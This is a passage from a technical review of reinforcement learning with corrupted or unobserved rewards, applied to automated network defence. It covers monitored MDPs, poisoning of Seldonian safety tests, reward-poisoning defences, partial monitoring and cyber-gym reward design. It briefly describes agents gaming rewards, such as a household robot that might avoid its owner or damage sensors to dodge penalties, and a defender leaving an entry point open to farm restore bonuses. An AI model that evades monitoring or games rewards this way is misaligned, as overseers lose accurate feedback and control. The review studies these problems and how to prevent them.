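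Their first result is that without any assumption about the errors, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which the true rewards are reversed, so a state with reward $r$ in the first, on a scale from 0 to 1, has reward $1-r$ in the second. The errors in the second world make the learner observe the same rewards as in the first. The learner therefore behaves identically in both, and its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. A defender with an empty incident log is in a similar position, because the log can be empty whether the network has no intruders or very careful ones.

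Limiting the number of states with false rewards does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which only two states have false rewards and the learner can move freely without getting trapped, yet average regret reaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be affected. With 100 such states, the learner can lose 99% of the available reward. This happens both to a learner that assumes the rewards it observes are true and to a Bayesian learner that treats them only as evidence about the true rewards. Both observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they never get evidence against a state that falsely appears good.

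The remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose is to let the learner find out about a state from elsewhere, which they call decoupled feedback. They prove that it can learn the true rewards if, for every state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The learner can observe the state's reward from somewhere known to be free of corruption.
- It can observe the reward from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ states give false readings. A majority vote then gives the right answer.

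For a network, the first condition might mean removing a disk and examining it on a machine the intruder has never touched. The second might mean comparing what a host reports about itself with readings from firewalls, neighbouring hosts and the company's internet provider. If two sources could be false, the defender needs at least five. The sources also have to fail separately, because five sensors that send their readings through one logging server count as a single source if an intruder controls that server.

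Where no other source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. An attacker who plants one very high false reward then gains little, because the learner will probably choose another state. If 0.1% of states have false rewards, the average regret is at most about 0.06 on the same scale, assuming that the learner can stay in any state and that good states are common. They also give a version without those assumptions, but describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Choosing at random among defence policies with low observed losses would help if only a few of them owed their good record to poor monitoring, but would not help much if most of them did.

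### How few false records it takes

Ozisik and Thomas studied what happens when someone deliberately corrupts the data used in a Seldonian safety test. Such a test usually evaluates a new policy on runs produced by an old one, using importance sampling. Each run's return is weighted by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one, so a run that the new policy would produce twice as often counts double. The average of the weighted returns estimates the new policy's performance, and the new policy passes if a lower confidence bound on that estimate is at least as high as the old policy's return.

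A single run can have a huge weight because the ratios from all its steps are multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action, ten such actions in a row give a weight of 1,024. The attacker in this study knows both policies, the data and the details of the test. It invents a run with the largest possible weight and the highest possible return, and adds $k$ copies to the data.

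Ozisik and Thomas tried the attack on a nine-cell grid and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment. In each, they picked a new policy that was worse than the old one, with a return of 0.728 against 0.797 on the grid and 0.145 against 0.218 for diabetes. The safety test used 1,500 genuine runs, and they averaged the results over 750 trials. With ordinary importance sampling, adding 49 invented runs (3.2% of the enlarged data set) was enough for the worse policy to pass in both settings. With weighted importance sampling, a common variant that rescales the weights by their total, one invented run was enough.

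Ozisik and Thomas explain that the variant estimates performance more accurately, so its lower bound was already close to the old policy's return and a small increase was enough to exceed it. The variant is therefore not necessarily the worse method. Still, an intruder with write access to the logs could easily supply one false record among 1,501.

Their more robust algorithm, Panacea, caps the weights. The user supplies the largest number of false runs to expect, $k$, and the largest amount $\alpha$ by which those runs may raise the lower bound. For ordinary importance sampling, the cap is

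$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} + \dfrac{k}{n+k}}$$

With 1,500 genuine runs, 49 false ones, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is about 3.1, so a run that would have counted a thousand times counts about three times. At this $\alpha$, 150 false runs did not make the algorithm accept the worse policy in either setting. For the weighted variant in the diabetes simulator, with $\alpha = 0.01$, the attack needed 65 false runs instead of one. Protection depends heavily on $\alpha$, because at $\alpha = 1$ one false run was enough again. A low cap also discards some genuine evidence for new policies, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often.

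Panacea's guarantee holds only if $k$ is truly an upper limit. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, said that how realistic this limit is could vary wildly between fields. Another pointed out that the attack is a worst case, and that it is hard to know how much milder ordinary data errors would be.

In the earlier example, where 15% of runs end in a loss and four in five losses go unreported, a record of 1,500 runs would contain about 180 with a false return because of missed intrusions. That is more than in the largest attack that Ozisik and Thomas plotted. Each false return should do less harm than one in an attack, because these are ordinary runs with no reason to have unusually large weights. For the same reason, capping the weights would do little to correct the error.

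### Defences against reward poisoning

Another group of methods defends against reward poisoning, the kind of attack Huang and Zhu studied, in which false rewards steer the learner towards a policy the attacker has chosen. These methods try to recover the true rewards from the false ones. Two papers from 2023 show what information such a defence needs.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker changes the rewards just enough to make its target policy beat every other policy by a certain margin. The attacker may therefore have lowered the return of a policy that trails the target by exactly that margin, but had no need to lower the return of one that trails by more. The defender finds every set of true rewards that could have led to the poisoned ones, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case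 return across them.

They illustrate this with a chain of four states. Under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34 and the attacker's target policy scores −0.42. The defence, which uses only the poisoned rewards, finds a policy that scores 0.03, recovering a little over half of the loss caused by the attack.

The result depends on knowing how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the attacker minimises the straight-line distance between the true and false rewards, the defender can compute the best defence efficiently and guarantee it a minimum score. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible if the attacker's measure could be anything. An intruder who wipes a log to hide a theft probably has no reason to keep the changes small, and may delete everything.

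Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study an attacker that adapts to the defender. In each of $T$ rounds, the attacker chooses how strongly to poison the rewards, the defender chooses a setting for its defence, and both adjust afterwards. The defender's total regret, compared with the best single setting in hindsight, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Total regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ if the attacker changes its strategy smoothly and the true rewards vary randomly rather than being chosen to hurt the defender. The paper also shows that a defender who ignores the structure of the attack or the poisoned rewards can keep losing at a constant rate.

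The defender in their model knows how the attack works, but not how strong it is in a given round. At the end of each round, the defender also learns its policy's score on the true rewards. A simulator can supply that score, but a company defending a live network usually cannot obtain it.

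## Deciding whether the missing reward can be learned, and paying to observe it

A company that cannot score every policy on its true rewards can still obtain some of those rewards, for example by sending an analyst to examine a host. Whether a learner can find a good policy from them depends on which rewards it could observe, how often it observes them, and how much each observation costs.

### The monitored MDP

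Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a model in which every step has a reward but the learner may not see it. In their example, a household robot gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it sees no penalty, even though the spill is just as bad. Parisi and colleagues warn that the robot might treat all behaviour as equally good whenever no reward arrives, or might learn to escape penalties by avoiding its owner or damaging the sensors.

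A monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, joins two decision processes. The environment is the ordinary problem, with a state $s^e$, an action $a^e$ and a reward $r^e$. The monitor decides whether the learner sees that reward. It has its own state $s^m$ (such as whether a sensor is on), its own actions $a^m$ (such as asking the owner) and its own reward $r^m$, which can be negative if monitoring uses up resources. At each step the learner sees both states and chooses both actions. It then receives $r^m$ and a report of the environment reward:

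$$\hat{r}^e = r^e \quad \text{or} \quad \hat{r}^e = \bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "no reward shown". The learner tries to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$, including every $r^e$ it does not observe.

The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment, so the learner may need several steps to observe a reward, such as moving to a room with a working sensor. The monitor can also fail at random.

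The monitor is assumed to be truthful, meaning that it may hide a reward but may not misstate it. This rules out cases such as a monitor that reports 0 at every step whatever the true reward, which Kazemipour and colleagues describe as pathological in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, but which is quite ordinary in security.

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Some rewards may stay hidden however long the learner tries. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal under every set of rewards that the learner cannot rule out, and unsolvable if no policy is. They call a problem hopeless if every policy would be optimal under some such set, as when the learner never sees any reward.

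Kazemipour and colleagues apply a stricter test, under which a single reward that can never be seen makes the problem unsolvable. The difference matters to a designer because some hidden rewards don't affect the decision. If a compromised printer could do at most 0.5 of damage a day and isolating it carries a penalty of 1, leaving it on is the right choice whatever the hidden damage is.

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the minimax-optimal policy. Among the problems that the learner cannot distinguish from the real one, they pick the one in which every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, and find the best policy for it. In one of their examples, the learner can go toward a snake, toward gold bars, or in a third direction that leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The learner never sees the result of going in the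 third direction, so the minimax-optimal policy is to take the gold, even if the chest is really there. When a problem is solvable under their definition, the minimax-optimal policy is also the best policy for the real problem.

### How Monitored MBIE-EB works

Kazemipour and colleagues developed Monitored Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus (Monitored MBIE-EB), an algorithm that finds such policies. It extends a method for ordinary MDPs that builds a model of the environment from experience and adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to each estimated reward, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried action $a$ in state $s$. The bonus encourages the learner to try actions it has seldom taken.

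The monitored version has a separate bonus for each thing that the learner doesn't know:

$$\tilde{R} = \bar{R}^e + \bar{R}^m + \frac{\beta^e}{\sqrt{N_e}} + \frac{\beta^m}{\sqrt{N_m}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$\bar{R}^e$ and $\bar{R}^m$ are the average rewards seen so far from the environment and the monitor. $N_m$ counts how often the learner has tried a monitor action in a given monitor state, and $N$ does the same for the environment and monitor together. The last term covers uncertainty about the next state. The environment count, $N_e$, goes up only when the learner sees the environment reward, so a visit with the monitor off does not reduce the bonus based on $N_e$.

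With this formula alone, a permanently hidden reward would keep its full bonus, so the learner would return to it forever. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore make the algorithm pessimistic about any environment reward it has never observed, replacing the estimate and its bonus with the lowest possible reward, $r^e_{\min}$.

Pessimism creates a new difficulty, because the learner now avoids rewards that are only hard to see. The algorithm therefore sets aside some runs, called observe episodes, in which the learner ignores its task and tries to reveal unseen rewards. Its incentive for each one is mainly an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. After $n$ failed attempts this estimate is

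$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

where $b$ is a confidence setting. With $b = 3$, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the learner gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. In all the other runs, it follows the pessimistic model. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of runs.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

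$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho}$$

$|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of a run, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of observing an environment reward.

The factor $1/\rho$ reflects the wait for each observation. If a reward is observed on one visit in twenty, the learner needs twenty visits on average to see it once. Because $\rho$ is the smallest such chance, one rarely observed reward can determine the bound for the whole problem. If the learner sees the losses on one type of device only 0.1% of the time, the factor is 1,000 even if it sees every loss on every other device. Kazemipour and colleagues also show, in a simpler problem where the state doesn't change, that no algorithm can do much better than $1/\rho$. A designer who wants faster learning therefore has to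 improve the monitoring.

The bound is of little use as a forecast. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factors involving $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ already multiply to 100 million. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not suggest practical settings, and they tuned the bonuses by hand for each environment.

### Results in small worlds

They compared the algorithm with Directed-E², which *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) introduced for the same kind of problem. Directed-E² goes to the combination of state and action it has tried least, and does so less often as it gains experience.

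One test was River Swim, a row of tiles with a current that pushes the learner left. The leftmost tile gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1, but attempts to move right often fail. All rewards are visible, so River Swim tests only how well an algorithm explores. Monitored MBIE-EB did much better on it than Directed-E².

The other test, Bottleneck, has hidden rewards. It is a grid where gold bars give a reward of 0.1, a treasure chest gives 1 and a snake gives −10. Some cells also give −10, but the learner can never observe that reward. A button switches the monitor on and off, and each step with the monitor on gives −0.2. The minimax-optimal policy goes to the chest by the shortest route that avoids the snake and the cells with hidden rewards, and turns the monitor off if it starts on.

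Monitored MBIE-EB found this policy when the monitor, once on, showed every reward outside the hidden cells. It also found the policy when the monitor showed those rewards only 5% of the time, but learning took much longer. Given an exact model of the 5% monitor from the start, the algorithm needed about 30% fewer steps on average.

Directed-E² kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with random estimates of their value and never observed anything that would correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually learn to avoid these cells if it started with pessimistic estimates, so its failure in Bottleneck is partly due to its initial settings. They also compared the two methods on 48 benchmarks from the earlier work, and Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

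These results are strong for small worlds in which a program can count its visits to every state. But in Bottleneck the hidden cells actually have the worst possible reward, so a pessimistic learner loses nothing by avoiding them. If one of those cells had held a better chest, the same policy would have missed it.

### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

Counting visits is impractical in a large problem, because most states never occur twice. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained a neural network to predict the reward for each state and action. They trained the network only on steps with a visible reward, but the learner used the network's predictions at every step.

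The test of this method used a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid, a problem with more than $10^{18}$ states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. It can give up 0.2 to see the reward for a step. Using the predicted rewards, it learned to water well and then stopped giving up reward to see the actual ones.

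Two simpler ways of handling hidden rewards did worse. A learner that replaced them with zeros took the penalty for monitoring at every step, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn it 0.8 with the monitor and nothing without it. A learner that discarded the steps with hidden rewards took the penalty whenever it watered. In a network, the hidden rewards are mostly losses, so replacing them with zeros would tend to discourage monitoring instead.

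In another version, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. A method that learns about each state separately cannot solve this problem, because nothing shows whether plants on the right need water. The network generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right, and the robot watered both halves about equally well.

The same kind of assumption failed when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed it, so it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation. A model trained on monitored laptops might likewise be accurate for unmonitored laptops but badly wrong about a hospital's infusion pumps, since isolating a pump could harm a patient.

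Their remedy is to train many networks and act cautiously where the networks' predictions differ. They trained 500 networks on the monitored half of a garden, then optimised the policy against the worst of ten drawn at random. With the ordinary reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per run. The cautious policy cut this to about a fifth and still watered the familiar plants. The figure of four is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8), but the reduction was consistent. This method helps with devices that look new. It would probably not help with a careful intruder on an ordinary laptop, because the laptop would look normal and the networks' predictions would not differ.

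### When silence goes into the log as zero

A security log can easily break the truthfulness assumption. If a detector misses an intruder and the log records zero loss for that day, the learner receives a reward of 0 when the true reward is −20, and the guarantees for Monitored MBIE-EB no longer apply. The log needs separate entries for confirmed losses, hosts that an analyst has confirmed are clean, and hosts that nobody has examined. Only the unexamined hosts should appear to the learner as $\bot$.

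The learner can still misjudge rewards when silence is relabelled as unknown. Monitored MBIE-EB averages the rewards it has observed, which is accurate only if large losses are as likely to be observed as small ones or none. In the running example, 160 of the 9,862 quiet checks (those without an alert) involve a compromised host, so the average reward for leaving a quiet host running is −0.32. Suppose the company hears about quiet hosts only when an outsider reports a theft. Every observed reward for them is then −20, and the learner will isolate them all to avoid a loss that it overestimates about sixtyfold. To get the average right, the company needs confirmed clean cases in their true proportion.

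Pessimism has a similar effect if nobody ever examines a quiet host. The learner treats leaving one running as a loss of 20 and isolating it as a loss of 1. It therefore isolates every host, which in the running example produces two and a half times the loss of doing nothing. It would shut down every unmonitored part of the network.

The algorithm assumes the worst-case reward for a given state and action only until it observes one reward for that pair, so how quickly it stops assuming the worst depends on how the designer groups hosts into states. If all quiet hosts share one state, a single inspection ends the worst-case assumption for all of them, including any that are very different from the inspected host. Giving each host its own state means that every host must be inspected separately.

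The Mon-MDP also assumes that the learner sees the full state of the environment. A defender cannot see whether a host is compromised, so the state has to be something visible, such as "laptop with no alert". This visible state may not satisfy the Markov assumption, because a hidden intruder who is present today affects what happens tomorrow.

### Why a learner may never choose to look

Many exploration methods rely on optimism, the assumption that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling show why this fails when observing the reward carries a penalty, using their corridor with a coin at each end and a button that reveals the coins' values. An optimistic learner gives both coins the same high value and goes to the nearer one, which is worth less. It doesn't observe the coin's reward, so its estimate stays high and it keeps going back. It never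 presses the button because the penalty for doing so is known.

The same problem arises in active reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees the reward for an action only if it pays a fixed price. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study it first for a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options. They measure regret over $n$ rounds as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\bigr)\right]$$

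where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward received, $c$ is the price of looking, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner looks and 0 otherwise. Taking an action and paying to see its reward is always worse by $c$ than taking the same action without looking. A rule that only asks which action looks best will therefore never pay.

The learner has to estimate how much the information will improve its later choices. Judging one look at a time makes it stop too soon, because a single observation rarely changes which option seems best. Krueger and colleagues' heuristic estimates how many looks, $\hat{m}$, it would take to change the learner's mind, and pays only while

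$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha \times \text{expected regret from committing now}$$

where $\alpha$ is a tuning parameter. For example, if a change of mind would take about 50 inspections at 0.3 each, the total cost is 15. With $\alpha = 1$, the learner keeps inspecting only if it expects to lose more than 15 by settling on its current favourite. In tests with prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic was never quite the best method, but it was more consistent than the others across prices.

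Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, which include the learner's uncertainty in the state. A planner can then compare observing the reward with other actions, because it can predict how the learner might use what it observes. Some information is worthless by this standard. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner should not incur a penalty to observe the reward of a state it will pass through whatever it does, such as the opening position in chess.

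In the repeated-choice problem, Krueger and colleagues find that the best strategy is to observe the reward for a number of rounds and then stop for good. If observing isn't worth its price in one round, it will be worth even less in the next, because the learner will know no more and have fewer rounds left to use what it finds. This argument holds only if the average rewards stay fixed, which is a poor assumption about intruders. A defender who stopped checking after a good year would have no way to notice a new method of attack. The model also shows the reward as soon as the learner pays, whereas a forensic examination may take days.

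### How much the feedback allows a learner to learn

Partial monitoring is a more general theory of learning from limited feedback. Two tables define each problem, known as a game. One gives the loss for every combination of action and outcome, and the other gives what the learner sees. The running example fits this form if an investigation costs $c$, always reveals the truth and stops the day's damage when it finds an intruder:

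| Action | Loss if the host is clean | Loss if it is compromised | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | Nothing |
| Isolate without examining | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Investigate, then isolate if compromised | $c$ | $c + 1$ | Whether it was compromised |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) divided games with two possible outcomes into four classes, apart from some degenerate cases. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for every game with finitely many actions and outcomes. The classes differ in how fast the worst-case regret of the best possible learner grows with the number of rounds $T$. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the intuitive meanings in the last column:

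| Class | Growth of regret | Value at $T$ = 10,000, without constants | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | No learning needed |
| Easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | Useful information has a small price |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | Useful information has a heavy price |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 10,000 | No information can identify the best action |

The defender's game can fall into three of these classes, depending on whether the defender can investigate and on the fixed loss $c$ from doing so. Let $q$ be the probability that a host is compromised. The expected loss is $20q$ for waiting, 1 for isolating and $c + q$ for investigating. If $c$ is below 0.95, the game is easy, because investigating has the lowest expected loss for some values of $q$, so the defender sometimes gets information from an action it would choose anyway. If $c$ is above 0.95, the game is hard, because investigating never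 has the lowest expected loss but the defender still needs it to choose between waiting and isolating. If the defender cannot investigate, the game is hopeless, because neither waiting nor isolating reveals anything.

The same calculation shows which hosts are worth investigating for the immediate benefit alone. For a host with an alert, $q$ is 0.29, and investigating beats isolating if $c$ is below 0.71. For a quiet host, $q$ is about 0.016, and investigating beats waiting only if $c$ is below about 0.31. If $c$ is between these two thresholds, a defender who considers only today's losses would investigate every alert and no quiet hosts, and would never find out if the risk to quiet hosts had risen.

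A game in the easy class may still lead to a large loss. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the classes describe only how regret grows with time, and that the constants in existing bounds for easy games can be arbitrarily large.

The basic theory also ignores what the defender knows about each host. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner see a description of each case before it acts, such as the text of an email. For hard games, the algorithm usually takes the action with the lowest estimated loss but sometimes picks one at random to gain information. For easy games, it chooses each action with a probability that falls as the action's estimated disadvantage rises. Regret grows with time at the best possible rate in both. This guarantee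 assumes that the learner's set of models includes the correct one and that outcomes do not depend on the learner's random choices. An intruder who hides after learning that a check is coming violates the second assumption. Balagopalan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on routing questions between a cheap and an expensive language model, so its performance in security is unknown.

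### Apple tasting

In some cases the defender can learn whether a host is compromised only by treating it as compromised. If technicians examine only the hosts they isolate, they will discover every false alarm but no missed intruders. Researchers call this apple tasting, because a taster finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives spam filtering as a common example. A user who opens a message sees whether the filter was right to deliver it, but rarely looks at the messages the filter removed.

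*Apple Tasting* (2023) defines learnability for a learner that predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. A set of possible rules is learnable if some algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of cases. To achieve this, the learner must sometimes predict 1 just to see the label. For example, a defender who always treats quiet hosts as safe will never receive a label that could show otherwise.

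Almost all earlier apple tasting algorithms made random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that every set of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, where one of the rules labels every case correctly, can be learned without randomness. A network defender still has a good reason to randomize, because an intruder who works out a fixed inspection schedule can avoid the hosts due for a check. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses which case in a pool to consider next. This is closer to a security team's position, since the team can decide where to look.

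### Checking quiet hosts at random

The simplest way for a defender to apply these ideas is to investigate a random sample of quiet hosts, meaning those with no alerts. For example, 1,000 host-days (such as 1,000 hosts on one day) might include 20 intrusions. The detector raises alerts for four of the intrusions and for about ten clean hosts, and analysts examine them all. The other 986 host-days are quiet, but 16 of them contain an undetected intrusion.

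Now suppose the company gives each quiet host-day a 5% chance of an investigation, which makes about 49 checks. On average these find 0.8 of the 16 hidden intrusions. Each find counts as 20, because a host had a one in twenty chance of selection:

$$\text{estimated intrusions} = 4 + 20 \times (\text{intrusions found by random checks})$$

The average of this estimate is $4 + 20 \times 0.8 = 20$, the correct value. Dividing reported losses by the detection probability $p$ works on the same principle, but the company has to guess $p$, whereas it knows the 5% exactly because it chose that number itself.

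One day's estimate is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 17. The random checks find nothing 44% of the time, which gives an estimate of 4. They find one intrusion 37% of the time, which gives 24, and two or more 19% of the time, which gives at least 44, so the estimate is never exactly 20. Averaging the estimates over 30 independent days reduces the standard deviation to about 3. A learner that adjusts its penalty for intrusions should therefore use an average over many days.

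More checks also help, but precision is expensive:

| Share of quiet host-days checked | Expected number of checks | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 17 |
| 10% | 99 | 12 |
| 20% | 197 | 8 |
| 50% | 493 | 4 |

The company can estimate the number of intrusions more precisely with the same 49 checks by concentrating them on the hosts most likely to be compromised. Every host must still have some chance of selection, and each intrusion found must be weighted by one divided by its host's chance. Suppose 12 of the 16 hidden intrusions are on 200 servers and the other four are on the remaining 786 hosts. Checking 12% of the servers and 3.2% of the other hosts lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 17.4 to about 14.5. Concentrating the checks further, on 20% of the servers and 1.2% of the other hosts, raises it to about 19.4, because each intrusion found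 outside the servers then counts as 83.

Random checks also fix some of the ways the monitored MDP fits security poorly. Within each group, clean and compromised hosts are equally likely to be checked, so the visible rewards have the right average. Quiet hosts now have some chance of revealing their reward, so the algorithm no longer has to stay pessimistic about them. At a 5% check rate, $\rho$ is at most 0.05, as in the harder version of Bottleneck, and the step bound is at least 20 times what it would be if the defender saw every reward.

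All of this assumes that an investigation finds every intruder present. If analysts miss one in five, the random checks account for 12.8 hidden intrusions on average instead of 16, and the estimated total falls from 20 to 16.8. More checks would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error. To correct it, the company needs to know how often its analysts miss an intruder, which it can measure by planting test intrusions among the hosts they examine.

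## Training in a simulator that shows the true outcome

A company can train its defender without paying for observations by using a cyber gym, a simulated computer network in which researchers train attacking and defending programs. The gym determines whether each attack succeeds, so it has a complete record of which hosts are compromised at every moment. A designer can calculate the reward from this record even if the learner sees only alerts, so the detection probability $p$ during training is 1 for every loss that the gym simulates.

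A simulator also lets the learner make mistakes that would wreck a real network, and it needs to make many of them. The experiments described below ran for up to 2.5 million steps. The designer can see every outcome in the simulator but still has to decide how to score each one.

### Many penalties or a single goal

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, count at least 32 cyber gyms and report that most, if not all, use dense rewards, which combine many hand-set penalties and bonuses. A typical example comes from CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in automated network defence. Its network has user computers, enterprise servers and an operational server that runs a factory's critical service. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, describe penalties of this kind:

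| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The intruder controls a user host, for each step | −0.1 |
| The intruder controls an enterprise server or the operational server, for each step | −1 |
| The intruder disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| The defender restores a host to its original condition | −1 |

The main argument for a dense reward is that it speeds up learning. A learner that receives a penalty for each compromised host can connect it with a recent decision, whereas one that receives a score only for complete success may explore for a long time before it gets one. A dense reward can also express priorities, such as protecting the server that runs the factory.

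The drawback is that every pair of penalties fixes how much one harm counts relative to another. Here, one disruption of the operational server counts as much as ten restores, or as 100 steps with an intruder on a user host. By these penalties alone, restoring a user host is worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise stay there for more than ten steps. This comparison ignores the intruder's need for a user host to reach the servers. The learner can discover that connection through trial and error, but the penalties discourage it from restoring user hosts.

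Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found no clear justification for the reward values in another gym, Yawning Titan. The reward terms they list include a bonus of 0.5 for doing nothing and a penalty of 1 per compromised node that applies only when more than 30% of nodes are compromised. By themselves, these two terms would reward a defender of 50 nodes for doing nothing while an intruder held 15 of them.

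A sparse reward avoids most of these comparisons by scoring only one or two outcomes, such as a completely clean network. "Sparse" and "dense" are relative terms. The 2023 study calls the CAGE 2 reward sparse because the penalties arrive only occasionally, while the 2026 study calls the same reward dense.

### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Reward shaping means adding small rewards along the way to help a learner find the goal. If the designer chooses them badly, the learner may pursue them instead of the goal. Suppose a defender earns a bonus of 1 each time it restores a compromised host. It could keep collecting the bonus by leaving the attacker's entry point open, so that there is always another host to restore.

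Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward whenever the network moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on where the run started, and the other is zero if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The additions then change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For example, let the potential be minus the number of compromised hosts, and take $\gamma = 1$. The defender gets −1 when the intruder takes a host and +1 for recovering it. These cancel, so the defender gains nothing by repeating the cycle. Bates and colleagues cite a 1999 proof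 of this result by Ng, Harada and Russell, and warn that other kinds of shaping may lead the learner away from the best policy.

The method is hard to apply to network defence because the defender sees only part of the network's state. In a gym, the designer can calculate the potential from the simulator's record. The additions still cancel, but many of them then reflect events that the learner cannot see. When an intruder takes over a host undetected, the learner receives −1 with no change in its observations, so it gets little guidance about what to do. The designer could instead base the potential on the number of open alerts, but this would favour any step that makes an alert disappear, whether or not the intruder has gone, and could slow learning. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential for network defence.

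### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

The 2026 study is the most thorough comparison of dense and sparse rewards for this task. Its simpler gym, Yawning Titan, simulates a network of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes in a line, which the attacker enters at a fixed point. Each episode, or simulated run, lasts 100 steps. At each step, the attacker attacks with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy. Attacks always succeed unless a decoy blocks them.

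To compare policies trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on any of them. Even the simulator's usual record was inadequate. A gym usually calculates the reward at the end of each step, after both sides have moved. If the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. Their ground-truth score counts these hidden compromises:

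$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\bigl(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\bigr)$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes during step $t$, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at the end of the step. Lower scores are better. If three nodes are compromised during a step and the defender restores one of them, the score is 3.

The order of moves also matters. Bates and colleagues tried the attacker moving first, the defender moving first, and a mixed order with a random start, in which the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. For each combination of reward, network size and order, they trained 25 policies with different random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The table gives averages over all three orders for policies trained with PPO.

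| Reward | Score at each step | Compromised nodes, all sizes (95% interval) | Compromised nodes, 50-node network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 (1.38–2.63) | 6.58 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 (2.02–3.36) | 9.75 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, with penalties for actions | 6.21 (5.10–7.32) | 16.06 |
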